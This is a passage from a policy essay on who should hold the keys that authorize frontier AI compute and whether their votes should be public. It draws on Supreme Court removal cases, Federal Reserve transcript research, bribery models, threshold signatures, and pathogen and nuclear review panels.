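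Congress also could not safely give the Fed authority over AI compute. In a footnote, the majority said it was not suggesting that Congress could assign the Fed additional regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy." Jones Day's *SCOTUS*, another law firm's analysis, reads this as a prohibition. The majority was more cautious than that, declining to approve such powers but not ruling on any. Still, controlling AI chips is so remote from monetary policy that a court would probably strike down a law giving the Fed that power. In dissent, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether all of the Fed's existing powers are close enough to monetary policy, and if not, whether they survive only because they are old.

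The exception may also be less secure than it looks. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority in both cases. According to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026), Justice Clarence Thomas thought the Constitution lets presidents fire Fed governors at will. The other three dissenters objected to how the majority had handled the case, but neither joined Thomas on the constitutional question nor endorsed the exception.

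### Keyholders whom a president could not fire

Under *Slaughter*, carrying out a federal law against private parties is executive power. A federal agency that decided who could run frontier AI would almost certainly be exercising that power. Congress could give its members long terms and limit how many seats each party holds, but the president could still fire them. Jones Day notes that the justices left open whether Congress may protect lower-ranking officials, but keyholders with the final say over frontier AI would hardly count as lower-ranking. Insulated American keyholders would therefore probably have to be outside the executive branch.

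Federal judges have the strongest protection because they keep their posts for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them. They already approve some government actions in advance when they issue search warrants. A judge could decide whether a request for AI agents broke a law against compiling files on journalists. But the Constitution limits judges to legal disputes and closely related tasks, so a law requiring them to decide whether a training run was worth the risk might be unconstitutional. Putting judges on a compute commission wouldn't insulate it from the president, because they would be using executive power there. The majority in *Slaughter* pointed out that when the chief justice sat on early federal boards, the president could remove him from those boards but not from the Supreme Court.

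Voters can do almost nothing about a bad judge. Judges have good throughput legitimacy because losing parties can appeal and judges usually explain their decisions. But their input legitimacy comes only from the president who nominated them and the senators who confirmed them, perhaps decades earlier. Congress might prefer a specialized court whose judges serve fixed terms, like the US Tax Court. In *Slaughter*, the Court left open whether Congress can protect such judges from removal. Sotomayor doubted that the majority's reasoning could explain such an exception.

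State officials answer to voters without answering to the president. If several governors or state attorneys general held keys, each would face a different electorate, often in a different year, so winning one national election wouldn't give the winner control of all the keys. This option comes closest to combining accountability with independence, although governors of the same party might still vote together. A state could require large data centers on its territory to use the lock.

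But federal law overrides conflicting state law, and states generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations. State keys would therefore work better against companies than against a president using government-owned chips. Congress could require state signatures, but the Supreme Court warned in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that having state officials carry out federal law would weaken the president's control of the executive. Some state keyholders would also answer to the wrong voters. Virginia has many data centers, so its voters would have a say over AI systems that affected people elsewhere.

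Private trustees could hold keys under a contract with the company that owns the chips. The president could not dismiss them, because they would not be government officials. *Slaughter* mentions Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts as bodies that Congress chartered without necessarily giving them executive power. The arrangement is legally safest when companies adopt it voluntarily. If Congress gave private trustees the power to stop other people's chips, courts might treat them as government officials or reject the delegation. Trustees also have the weakest claim to public authority, since the company or its founders would normally choose them, and the people the contract was supposed to restrain might be the only ones able to enforce it.

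The president cannot dismiss a foreign government or an international body, and American voters cannot hold one accountable. The Senate could approve a treaty letting such a body authorize the use of frontier compute, and the required two-thirds vote would give the arrangement some input legitimacy at the start. A later president might withdraw from the treaty. The Supreme Court declined to stop Jimmy Carter from ending a defense treaty with Taiwan in 1979 and has never settled whether Congress can prevent such a withdrawal. American courts might also refuse to let a foreign body make binding decisions about how Americans use their property.

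If Congress gives up the veto, it could instead have an insulated panel examine requests, question the applicants and report to it before the compute ran, leaving the decision to officials whom the president can fire. *Slaughter* still allows Congress to create independent bodies to help with its own work, and an earlier ruling put investigating and gathering information in that category. The panel's members could warn Congress about an abuse but could not stop it themselves.

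## Published and secret votes at the US central bank

A president who wants to fire a keyholder for refusing a request must first find out who refused. Secret votes could therefore replace some of the protection that US courts no longer enforce. But secrecy would keep voters and legislators from learning who approved an abuse, and keyholders who never have to defend their decisions may not prepare for them properly.

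Some of the best evidence on how public exposure changes a committee's behavior comes from the Federal Reserve. In 1993 the officials who set US interest rates learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of discussions they had thought were private, and that the public would eventually be able to read them.

### How the transcripts became public

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates, has 19 seats. Seven belong to the Fed's governors in Washington and twelve to the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks. All members join the discussion, but only 12 vote at any one time.

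Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) explains that before reusing the tapes, staff typed a nearly word-for-word transcript and filed a copy. Members believed that no record survived once the tapes were reused, and most learned of the transcripts on a conference call in October 1993, while a congressional committee was pressing the Fed to be more open. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements." The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after five years, and in 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

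The Fed was already publishing members' votes, but the change exposed what they said, which can differ a great deal from how they voted. According to corrected figures for Meade's *The FOMC* (2005), voting members spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time between 1989 and 1997, but officially dissented only 7.5% of the time. Some may have thought a small disagreement wasn't worth a formal dissent, or that frequent dissents would weaken the Fed. Meade cites a larger gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in private conference votes and 9% in official decisions.

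A unanimous vote at the Fed can still mask disagreement. In June 2026 the FOMC voted unanimously to leave interest rates unchanged, but Fortune (2026) reported that the minutes confirmed a "family fight" over what to do next. If compute keyholders published only their votes, a 5–0 approval could likewise hide serious doubts.

### Why experts might conform

Economists who study career concerns assume that experts want to look competent as well as make good decisions. Suppose that 80% of compute requests of a certain kind are safe. A good keyholder judges them correctly 90% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, and outsiders think each keyholder is equally likely to be good or poor. If keyholders vote honestly, a good one approves 74% of requests (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a poor one approves 50%. An outsider should therefore put the chance that a keyholder is good at 60% after seeing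 an approval and 34% after seeing a refusal.

A refusal hurts the keyholder's reputation before anyone knows whether it was right. So a keyholder who has doubts about a request, but isn't sure how far to trust them, has a reason to approve it anyway. Andrea Prat showed in 2005 that making an expert's actions visible can strengthen this incentive to conform. Gilat Levy found the opposite in 2007 for committee members who know how good they are. They vote against the expected view more often when others can see their votes, because dissent makes them look confident.

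Exposure can also improve decisions, because members have more reason to do the work when outsiders can tell more easily who has done it. Hansen and colleagues call this the discipline effect. Theory alone can't determine whether this effect outweighs the pressure to conform.

### What changed at the meetings

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) compared what members said before and after the 1993 discovery, using 72 meetings under Greenspan between 1989 and 1997. Members became less likely to voice disagreement with his proposals. In an earlier version (Meade and Stasavage 2004), they reported this both for interest rates and for the "bias," which way the committee was leaning on its next move.

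A weakness of a simple before-and-after comparison is that other things changed too. The Fed issued its first post-meeting statement in February 1994, only months after members learned about the transcripts (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). Announcing decisions immediately could have given members a separate reason to present a united front.

Hansen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing newer members with more experienced ones. A recession or a new press policy affects the whole committee, but newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so exposure should affect them more. The study followed the 19 members serving at the time of the discovery and used software to count their words and sort them into topics. The figures below compare members whose Fed experience differs by 20 years, and are given as percentages of the average before the change.

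| Part of the meeting | Change among newcomers, relative to veterans |
|---|---|
| Discussion of the economy | 48% more numbers; less overlap with colleagues' topics |
| Discussion of interest rates | 78% more numbers; 34% fewer statements; 52% fewer questions; 3.5% more likely to avoid dissenting language |

Members prepare for the discussion of the economy over several weeks, and newcomers seem to have prepared better once they knew that people would read what they said. In the discussion of interest rates, which Greenspan opened with his own view, newcomers became quieter and more agreeable. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the test as if the change had happened in October 1990, these differences almost entirely disappeared.

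The evidence of conformity is weaker than it sounds. The 3.5% effect is small, and the committee as a whole showed no clear change on that measure. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's record of dissent instead, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The drop in questions seems more worrying for a compute scheme, because keyholders who don't question each other may all miss the same problem.

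Hansen and colleagues think better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. After 1993, the topics newcomers raised better predicted what their colleagues, and Greenspan in particular, would discuss at the next meeting. This suggests newcomers had more useful things to say, though they could have gained influence without being right.

In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) used 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often members were right. After the change, governors' rate of disagreement with the chair fell by about ten percentage points, from 29%, and regional presidents' rate fell by about four, but they estimate that exposure made correct recommendations more likely overall. It led to more errors in booms but fewer in recessions, mainly because members suppressed their usual leanings to look competent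 and unbiased. The estimate depends on using a model to infer which policy was correct, so it is less certain than the fall in disagreement.

The regional presidents also became more responsive to unemployment in their own districts. If state governors or attorneys general held keys, publishing their votes would encourage them to listen to their own voters, which is the reason to choose them, but it might also make it harder for a governor whose state wanted a new data center to refuse a dangerous request. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that larger differences between regions caused more policy errors when members expected publication, and had no effect when they didn't.

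### Moving the argument elsewhere

Formal dissent among the governors nearly disappeared after the change. Calomiris (2020) counts 208 dissents by governors from 1957 to 2013, only four of them after 1993. Regional presidents dissented 72 times from 1994 to 2013. Calomiris thinks members now negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. The governors share offices with the chair, who could easily talk to them in advance. Hansen and colleagues quote a former governor, Laurence Meyer, who recalled that the chairman visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning.

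Dissent has also varied under the same publication rules, so exposure can't be the only explanation. Lacker (2024) counts 0.73 dissents per meeting under Ben Bernanke, 0.70 under Janet Yellen and 0.31 under Jerome Powell. But if a compute scheme published keyholders' discussions, some of the real argument would probably move into private calls.

The Bank of England tried to protect part of the discussion. In 2014 it asked Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, to review how it published its meetings. On his advice, it stopped recording the first day, when members discuss the economy, and began to publish transcripts of the second, when they argue for a decision. Ellen Meade said in an interview with Hays, *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, that the Bank waits about seven or eight years to release the transcripts. The idea is that people need to be able to say half-formed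 or even foolish things before they commit themselves.

This is sensible, but it doesn't fit the American evidence very well. FOMC members showed the clearest gains in preparation when they discussed the economy, and the conformity appeared when they discussed interest rates. The Bank of England stopped recording the kind of discussion that seems to have benefited most from exposure. Keyholders could instead publish their written analysis of each request and keep the argument that follows private.

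Warsh may bring some of these ideas to the Fed. In May, Kitco's *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026) quoted him as saying that members "instinctively tend to hedge their bets" when they know the Fed will release the tapes. Since taking over, he has cut the post-meeting statement from 341 words to 132. In November, Raw Story's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026) reported that he was also reducing how often the committee votes on interest rates. Meade, who worked at the Fed until 2021, isn't sure its debates need fixing, since members can also disagree in prepared speeches.

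### How a briber could buy five votes for $500

Dal Bó (2007) showed in *Bribing Voters* that bribing five people can be much cheaper than bribing one if the briber can see how each person votes.

Suppose five keyholders follow a 3-of-5 rule and all think a request is dangerous. Each would need $1 million to accept the harm from its approval. For now, assume they care only about the result and the money, not about the act of signing. A company that wants the compute offers each of them, in private, $100 to sign, plus another $1 million if the signature is decisive, meaning that the request would have failed without it.

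| Other keyholders who sign | Result of refusing | Result of signing |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | $0 | $100 |
| Two | $0 | $100 ($1,000,100 in bribes, minus $1 million in harm) |
| Three or four | −$1,000,000 | −$999,900 |

Whatever the others do, each keyholder is $100 better off signing, so all five sign. The request needs only three signatures, so nobody's signature is decisive and the company never has to pay the $1 million. It spends $500 on a decision that does $5 million of harm to the keyholders alone. Bribing one keyholder with sole authority would have cost just over $1 million.

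The keyholders can't escape by promising each other to refuse unless they can enforce the promise, because each would still gain $100 by breaking it. A 4-of-5 rule doesn't help either, since five signatures are still one more than the request needs. A 5-of-5 rule makes every signature decisive, so the company has to pay just over $5 million, but it also makes refusals cheap to buy. A rival who wants to block the request can offer each keyholder $100 to refuse, plus full compensation if they turn out to be the only one refusing. If they all refuse, the rival pays a total of $500.

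Real keyholders would have consciences, and many would fear prison. They would also have to trust the briber to pay, since no court would enforce the deal. Suppose each keyholder would need $200,000 to make up for the guilt and lost reputation of signing a dangerous request, whether or not the signature matters. The company would then have to pay that much to everyone it bribes. It needs to bribe only four keyholders, because with four signatures none is decisive, so the total rises to about $800,000. That is far more than $500 but still less than the price of bribing one keyholder with sole authority.

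A simpler bribe can also work. *Buying voters*, a later paper, considers a flat bribe for each favorable vote in a committee of three whose members don't know how much the others object. In one possible outcome, everyone accepts because each member expects the others to accept and so thinks refusing would change nothing.

### What secrecy does to bribes and threats

If the company can see only whether the chips unlock, it can't tell who signed or whether any one signature was decisive. It can still offer money that depends on the result. To be confident of three signatures, it would have to promise three keyholders slightly over $1 million each if the request passes, and then actually pay them. Secrecy therefore raises the price from $500 to about $3 million, which a company with billions of dollars at stake could still afford.

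This calculation leaves out an advantage of visible votes, which is that exposure can end a corrupt keyholder's career. If secrecy removed that loss completely, visible votes in the example would be harder to buy than secret ones only when each keyholder's loss from signing exceeded $750,000. Dal Bó recommends secrecy unless the people watching are well informed and can put strong pressure on each member. Public votes also let voters replace only the members who voted badly. After a secret vote, they would have to keep or dismiss everyone together, which is a serious problem if keyholders are elected.

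Dal Bó thought public votes were reasonable at the Fed because its members' regional ties were not a problem there. Iaryczower and colleagues found that regional presidents paid more attention to local unemployment after 1993, which casts some doubt on that. A government can also make its offer to the people a keyholder represents. If a US president promised federal money to any state whose governor cast the decisive vote, voters in that state might reward the governor for signing.

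Dal Bó's briber can only pay, but the same reasoning works for threats. Suppose a president warns that any keyholder whose refusal blocks a request will face a ruinous investigation, and that any other refusal will bring some smaller trouble. If the investigation is worse than the harm from approval, each keyholder does better by signing. Even a 5-of-5 rule gives no protection, because the president doesn't have to carry out any of the threats when everyone signs.

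Secret votes prevent the president from singling out the person who refused, but not from threatening to fire all five members if the request fails. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably fire an entire American commission. That would be much more conspicuous than firing one person, and it would remove the president's allies too. If the compute stopped unless the commission approved its use, nobody would be left to approve the next request.

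A secret vote protects against bribery only if the system that hides it keeps out spies. If a briber learns how people voted and the public doesn't, bribes are as cheap as they would be with public votes, and the keyholders don't have to fear exposure.

### Signatures that name or hide the signers

The simplest threshold lock collects a separate signature from each keyholder and counts them. Whoever runs the hardware can see who signed, so a government with its own data center would see who approved each of its requests. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) calls this kind of signature accountable and compares it with a kind that hides the signers. An accountable signature identifies everyone who took part, and one group of signers can't frame another.

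A private threshold signature looks the same whichever keyholders produced it. The method resembles hiding a number as the point where a curve crosses an axis. Three points determine a parabola, so if five keyholders each know one point, any three can work out where it crosses, but two can't. Nobody can tell from the answer which three did it. In a real scheme, the hidden number is the signing key, and the keyholders combine partial signatures so that nobody has to assemble the key. The chips check the combined signature against a single public key.

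Boneh and Komlo's own scheme tries to get the benefits of both. A party called the combiner merges the keyholders' partial signatures into one signature that anyone can check. The public can't tell who signed, or even how many signatures the rule required. But the signature also contains the signers' encrypted identities, which a designated tracer has the key to read. If the chips later turned out to have run an illegal surveillance program, a court acting as tracer could identify the keyholders who approved it.

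This depends heavily on the combiner and the tracer. The combiner handles the partial signatures, so a president who controlled it might learn who had signed, and one who controlled the tracer certainly could. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, propose a version that doesn't rely on a single trusted party for each job. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* adds hidden witnesses because the original scheme doesn't restrain the tracer. Both are improvements, but someone still has to choose the people who fill these roles, which raises much the same question as choosing the keyholders.

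Cryptographic signatures are also an incomplete voting record. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chips unlock after three signatures, which don't show whether the other two keyholders objected, were on vacation or never opened the request. A failed request produces no finished signature for the tracer to examine. If the public needs to know who wrongly blocked compute for a hospital, the rules must require keyholders to sign their refusals too.

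A corrupt keyholder could also deliberately defeat the secrecy, for example by showing the briber a partial signature or handing over the private key. Voting booths exist partly to stop people from proving how they voted. Keyholders might need something similar, such as a supervised room with a device that never releases the key and keeps no record they could take away.

### Delays, tallies and unsigned reasons

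Designers can also decide what to publish and when. Each option benefits both the public and people who want to influence the keyholders.

| What the public learns | How a briber or an angry official could use it | What voters and legislators could do |
|---|---|---|
| Every keyholder's vote, immediately | Reward or punish a decisive vote | Judge each keyholder |
| Every keyholder's vote, years later | Do the same, after a long wait | Judge each keyholder, too late to affect the decision |
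| The tally, without names | Reward or punish the whole group | See how divided the keyholders were |
| The result, with names available through a tracer | Reward or punish the whole group, or try to control the tracer | Identify the signers after an abuse |
| The result and unsigned reasons | Reward or punish the whole group, or guess who wrote what | Judge the reasoning but not the person |

Delaying publication of votes works better against threats than against bribes, because a politician may have left office before the names come out, but a large company can wait and then offer a job. Five years is too short to protect keyholders from an American president who serves two terms, because votes from the first three years would become public while the president was still in office. A delay also doesn't make people speak as they would in private, since members of the FOMC changed how they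 spoke even when publication was five years away.

Even without names, a unanimous tally reveals how everyone voted. Dal Bó also found that a briber could in theory buy a committee cheaply by making payments depend on the tally. Such schemes are complicated and fragile, and they would be hard to keep secret because they work only if everyone knows about the offers.

Publishing unsigned reasons would show whether the keyholders had understood a request and let the minority explain why it disagreed. But with only five possible authors, people who know them might recognize a style or a favorite argument. Hiding who the keyholders are, as the US government has done with some reviewers of dangerous pathogen research, would make that harder, but then the public couldn't check them for conflicts of interest.

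For insulated keyholders, a reasonable compromise would be to publish unsigned reasons with each decision and release the names after about eight years. A court could identify the signers sooner if there were good evidence of a crime. The law would have to define that evidence narrowly, or a president could accuse the keyholders of a crime just to find out who had refused.

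## US panels that review dangerous pathogen research

A US advisory board came close to this compromise in 2012, when it voted on whether journals should publish experiments that had made bird flu more contagious. It released the vote count and the reasons on both sides, but not how each member voted. The government later gave similar questions to a committee whose members and discussions it kept secret. Both panels judged work that could harm people far outside the laboratory, and some of their evidence was dangerous to publish.

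### The bird flu votes

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that by 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread between people. Two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research, then made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use in place of humans in flu experiments. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands mutated the wild virus and let it evolve in ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team put a mutated H5N1 gene into a milder flu virus.

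The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them. The board's 22 voting members came from fields such as biology, medicine, national security and law. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, they spent more than five weeks on emails and conference calls before recommending in November 2011 that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board had no legal power over the journals.

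In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, mostly of flu researchers, called for full publication, and NIH asked the board to reconsider. The board met in private on March 29 and 30 to read revised versions of both papers. NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws would make it impossible to set up a system for sharing the details selectively in time. This effectively ruled out the option they had chosen in November, leaving them to choose between publishing and not publishing. They backed publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12–6, provided Fouchier first clarified some of the science.

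Collins may well have been right about the legal obstacles, but officials can greatly influence a vote by deciding which options are practical. If a company told compute keyholders that it couldn't run a training job with extra safeguards by a deadline, some might approve the job without the safeguards.

### What outsiders could contest

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains the board's 12–6 split. To the majority, Fouchier's mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets, but the minority thought they did. The majority also expected publishing the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. The minority replied that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread. An outside expert on surveillance could assess that argument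 without seeing the list of mutations.

The count also showed how close the decision was. If three of the twelve had switched sides, the board would have tied.

Members soon criticized the process too. Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher on the board, complained in a letter that the presentations had been one-sided and favored publication. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he had too little time to assess new data that had not been peer reviewed. The board's director at NIH disagreed with Osterholm, but a congressman wrote to NIH and the White House to ask how they had reached their decisions. The published split vote only partly explains this scrutiny, because somebody also leaked Osterholm's letter and Relman spoke to a reporter.

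Because the votes had no names attached, outsiders couldn't check whether board members with NIH grants voted differently from the others. This mattered because NIH had paid for the flu research, managed the board, and funded scientists who sat on it. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted it had crossed his mind that a vote against publication might put that funding at risk, though he said he had followed his conscience in supporting both papers. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the idea of revenge "preposterous."

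The vote didn't stay entirely secret either, because members could say how they had voted. The acting chair, Paul Keim, declined to. The count alone left 18,564 possible groups of six dissenters among the 18 who voted, and 4,368 remained once Relman and Imperiale had made their positions known. Dissenters on a small panel would be much easier to identify. If five keyholders split 3–2, there are ten possible pairs of dissenters, and if one keyholder from each side speaks up, only three people could be the other dissenter. A president who wanted to know who had refused a request could ask each keyholder and assume that anyone who wouldn't answer had refused it.

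### The committee with secret members

The board saw the bird flu papers only after the experiments were over. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted a framework for reviewing the riskiest projects before funding them. It covered enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are germs that researchers have made more contagious or more harmful and that could spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death.

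Reviewing experiments in advance was an improvement, but HHS did it in secret. The framework listed the kinds of expertise the reviewers should have, such as biosafety, law and ethics, but HHS didn't name them. Even in 2022 the public knew only the name of the chairman, Chris Hassell, according to a congressional letter described in The Federalist's *Secretive committee on risky virus research should be more open chair says* (2022). The letter also said that Hassell had accepted the need for more transparency. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, reported in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* that only the NSABB and a few members of Congress knew who else was on the committee.

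By July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects to the committee, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Researchers changed three of them to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved certain especially dangerous germs and toxins. Most of those probably didn't meet the definition for the committee's review, so the comparison doesn't prove that NIH was hiding anything. But an internal NIH panel decided which outside proposals to refer, and researchers could avoid the review by removing the risky part. That is an improvement only if the work itself becomes safer, rather than just being described differently. Compute keyholders would have the same weakness if somebody else decided which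 requests were risky enough to need their signatures.

In January 2019 the public learned that HHS had approved new experiments of this kind without announcing the approvals or publishing any analysis of the risks. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) objected that nobody outside the department could tell why it thought the work was acceptable. Tom Inglesby directed a center for health security at Johns Hopkins, and Marc Lipsitch was an epidemiologist at Harvard. They wanted HHS to publish the reviewers' names, its estimate of the risks and benefits, and any dissenting views before it paid for an experiment. In *Perspectives on Transparency and Security Regarding Enhanced PPP Research*, Inglesby (2020) also asked that the public be given a chance to comment.

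Agencies don't publish reviews of ordinary grants, and Inglesby and Lipsitch thought that was reasonable. If reviewers choose the wrong cancer study, the main loss is the better study the money could have funded, whereas the wrong virus experiment could cause a pandemic that kills people who never heard of it. The same distinction would be useful for compute. Keyholders might owe the public little explanation for approving a company's weather model, but a lot for approving a training run that could endanger people in other countries.

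Inglesby and Lipsitch also wanted the NIH director or the health secretary to sign each approval personally. This would give the public somebody to blame, which is what Chief Justice Roberts wanted from presidential control of agencies. The official still couldn't skip the expert review. And they proposed requiring the consent of state public health authorities, because an accident would probably start as a local outbreak.

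### Reasons for secrecy

The NSABB examined the HHS process and gave the main arguments for confidentiality. NSABB (2023) said that the process protected personal and proprietary information and made open discussion easier, but needed more transparency to earn public trust. The government had also asked the board in January 2020 how to balance security against openness, according to minutes from NSABB (2022).

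These reasons justify keeping different things secret. Security and trade secrets are reasons to withhold details of an experiment, but not the names of its reviewers. The 2012 report described a disagreement over whether a virus was deadly and airborne without explaining how to make the virus. Candor is a good reason to hold the discussion in private, and evidence from the Federal Reserve suggests that people ask fewer questions when they expect others to read the transcript. But reviewers can still publish their conclusions afterward.

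Harassment is the best reason to hide reviewers' names. Scientists who spoke publicly about COVID-19 received threats, and reviewers who approved a virus experiment that went wrong could expect the same. But this seems a poor reason to protect only the most powerful reviewers. In June 2025, NIH told the research institutions it funds to post the minutes of their local biosafety committees, and it began publishing those committees' membership lists. The national committee reviewed more dangerous work than these local committees, but less about it was public. GAO had recommended in 2023 that HHS disclose the makeup and expertise of its reviewers, and HHS had not done so by December 2025.

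HHS did publish short accounts of the four projects. For two of them, the committee recommended changes and concluded that no safer method could feasibly answer the same question. An outside virologist might want to challenge that conclusion, but couldn't without knowing which alternatives the committee had considered.

### The 2026 policy

In May 2024, the White House issued a policy to combine the overlapping rules for dangerous biological research. Agencies had a year to prepare, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful in specified ways. The government issued the replacement on July 20, 2026 (United States Government, 2026).

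The new policy bans federal funding for research that meets its definition of dangerous gain-of-function. A single "independent third-party" body must review projects that might meet the definition and recommend to the funding agency whether they should go ahead. The body is less independent than its name suggests, because the funding agencies create it and government officials can sit on it. It must report publicly on its recommendations every year, leaving out sensitive information, and must "provide the names" of its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The policy doesn't specify whether the public gets those names. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the HHS preparedness office's page about the policy, calls the body "public-facing," which suggests that the public might get them. The policy doesn't require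 the body to publish its votes or dissents.

The policy does address the referral problem. Researchers must state in writing whether their project might qualify, and the new body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative answers each year. At the 25% rate, an institution that hid one project would have a one-in-four chance of having it audited that year, and an institution that hid three would have about a 58% chance of having at least one audited. A compute scheme could similarly audit a random sample of the jobs that operators had classified as routine.

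Agencies had 90 days, until October 18, to set up the body, but they do not appear to have announced its members by early December. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists, so research remains stopped by default and officials can prolong the suspension by appointing nobody. The suspension is already holding up tuberculosis research. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern the disease, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

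The same article reports that Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter rules, thought the policy could prove too loose or too strict, depending on how officials applied it. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories could stop research the country needs to respond to outbreaks. Reviewers' reasons matter more when the rules are this vague, because researchers have to learn what the rules mean from earlier decisions.

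The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would give reviewers more power by creating a Life Sciences Research Security Board. A Senate committee sent the bill to the full Senate that September. According to GAO, the board would approve funding as well as review it, so its members would be more like keyholders than advisers. After *Slaughter*, however, a president could probably fire them.

### Published votes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

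The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work, is much more open. Its five commissioners decide most policy questions in writing. Each fills in a vote sheet, usually with comments, and the commission posts the sheets on its website, except for some on security and personnel matters.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also publishes dissents from its licensing decisions. In February 2012, seven weeks before the final bird flu vote, the commission voted 4–1 to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because the license didn't require the company to make the safety changes that regulators were planning after the Fukushima disaster. Anyone could compare Jaczko's reasons with the majority's, opponents could challenge the decision in court, and senators could ask the commissioners about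 their votes before confirming them for another term.

A president can also read the vote sheets. Trump fired one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and Hanson said it was without cause. There is no public evidence that a particular vote led to the dismissal. But commissioners have a reason not to write dissents if they expect the White House to read them and have no enforceable protection from removal.

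### What keyholders should publish

Compute keyholders should at least publish their names and financial interests, even if this exposes them to some harassment. If they were anonymous, outsiders couldn't check for conflicts of interest, while the government that appointed them would still know who they were. Paying for their personal security would be a better response to threats than anonymity.

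The people who authorize frontier AI compute should also publish their vote count and both sides' reasons, as the NSABB did. For a large training run, they should publish these before the run starts, while a convincing objection can still stop it. They could leave out technical details that would help an attacker or a competitor. Publishing only the decision would protect very little else, and would hide the disagreements that outsiders are best placed to examine.

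Elected keyholders should publish their votes by name immediately, as nuclear commissioners do. For keyholders insulated from voters, waiting several years still seems better, because publishing sooner could expose them to bribes and threats. They would also need a rule against revealing their own votes early, which the NSABB's members apparently didn't have.

Some requests would be too secret to publish anything about. If a government wanted AI agents to track a foreign spy, publishing even the subject of the request could warn the target. The keyholders would then have to give their reasons to a much smaller audience, such as a committee of legislators with security clearances.

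## Congressional oversight of covert action and secret surveillance

Congress already has two committees that hear about operations too secret to announce. The president normally has to tell them about a covert action before it starts, but the committees can't forbid it. For much of the spying inside the United States, the government needs approval from a court that also works in secret. Both arrangements date from the 1970s, so they have a long record of handling requests that officials can't describe in public.

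### How Congress learns of a covert action

A covert action is an attempt to influence events abroad while hiding the American role, for example by secretly arming a rebel group. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must first issue a finding, a written decision that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name the agencies taking part and disclose any significant role for outsiders, and it can't authorize anything illegal. In an emergency the president can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours, but agencies can't spend money on the action until the president has issued a finding.

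The president must then report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests," the president may tell only the Gang of Eight, which consists of the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each committee. The president must explain the restriction to them in writing and give the other committee members a general description of the finding. After 180 days, the president must either show the finding to all committee members or give the Gang of Eight new reasons for the restriction. The law doesn't limit how often a president can renew it.

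The eight are always four Democrats and four Republicans, because each of the two parties in Congress fills its own leadership posts. A president can't fire them or leave the opposition's seats empty, as presidents have done at bipartisan commissions. This makes them a good group to hear secret requests for compute that might be used against the opposition.

A president who gives Congress no advance notice of a covert action must inform the full intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* points out that the president can't restrict this late notice to the Gang of Eight.

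### Notice without a veto

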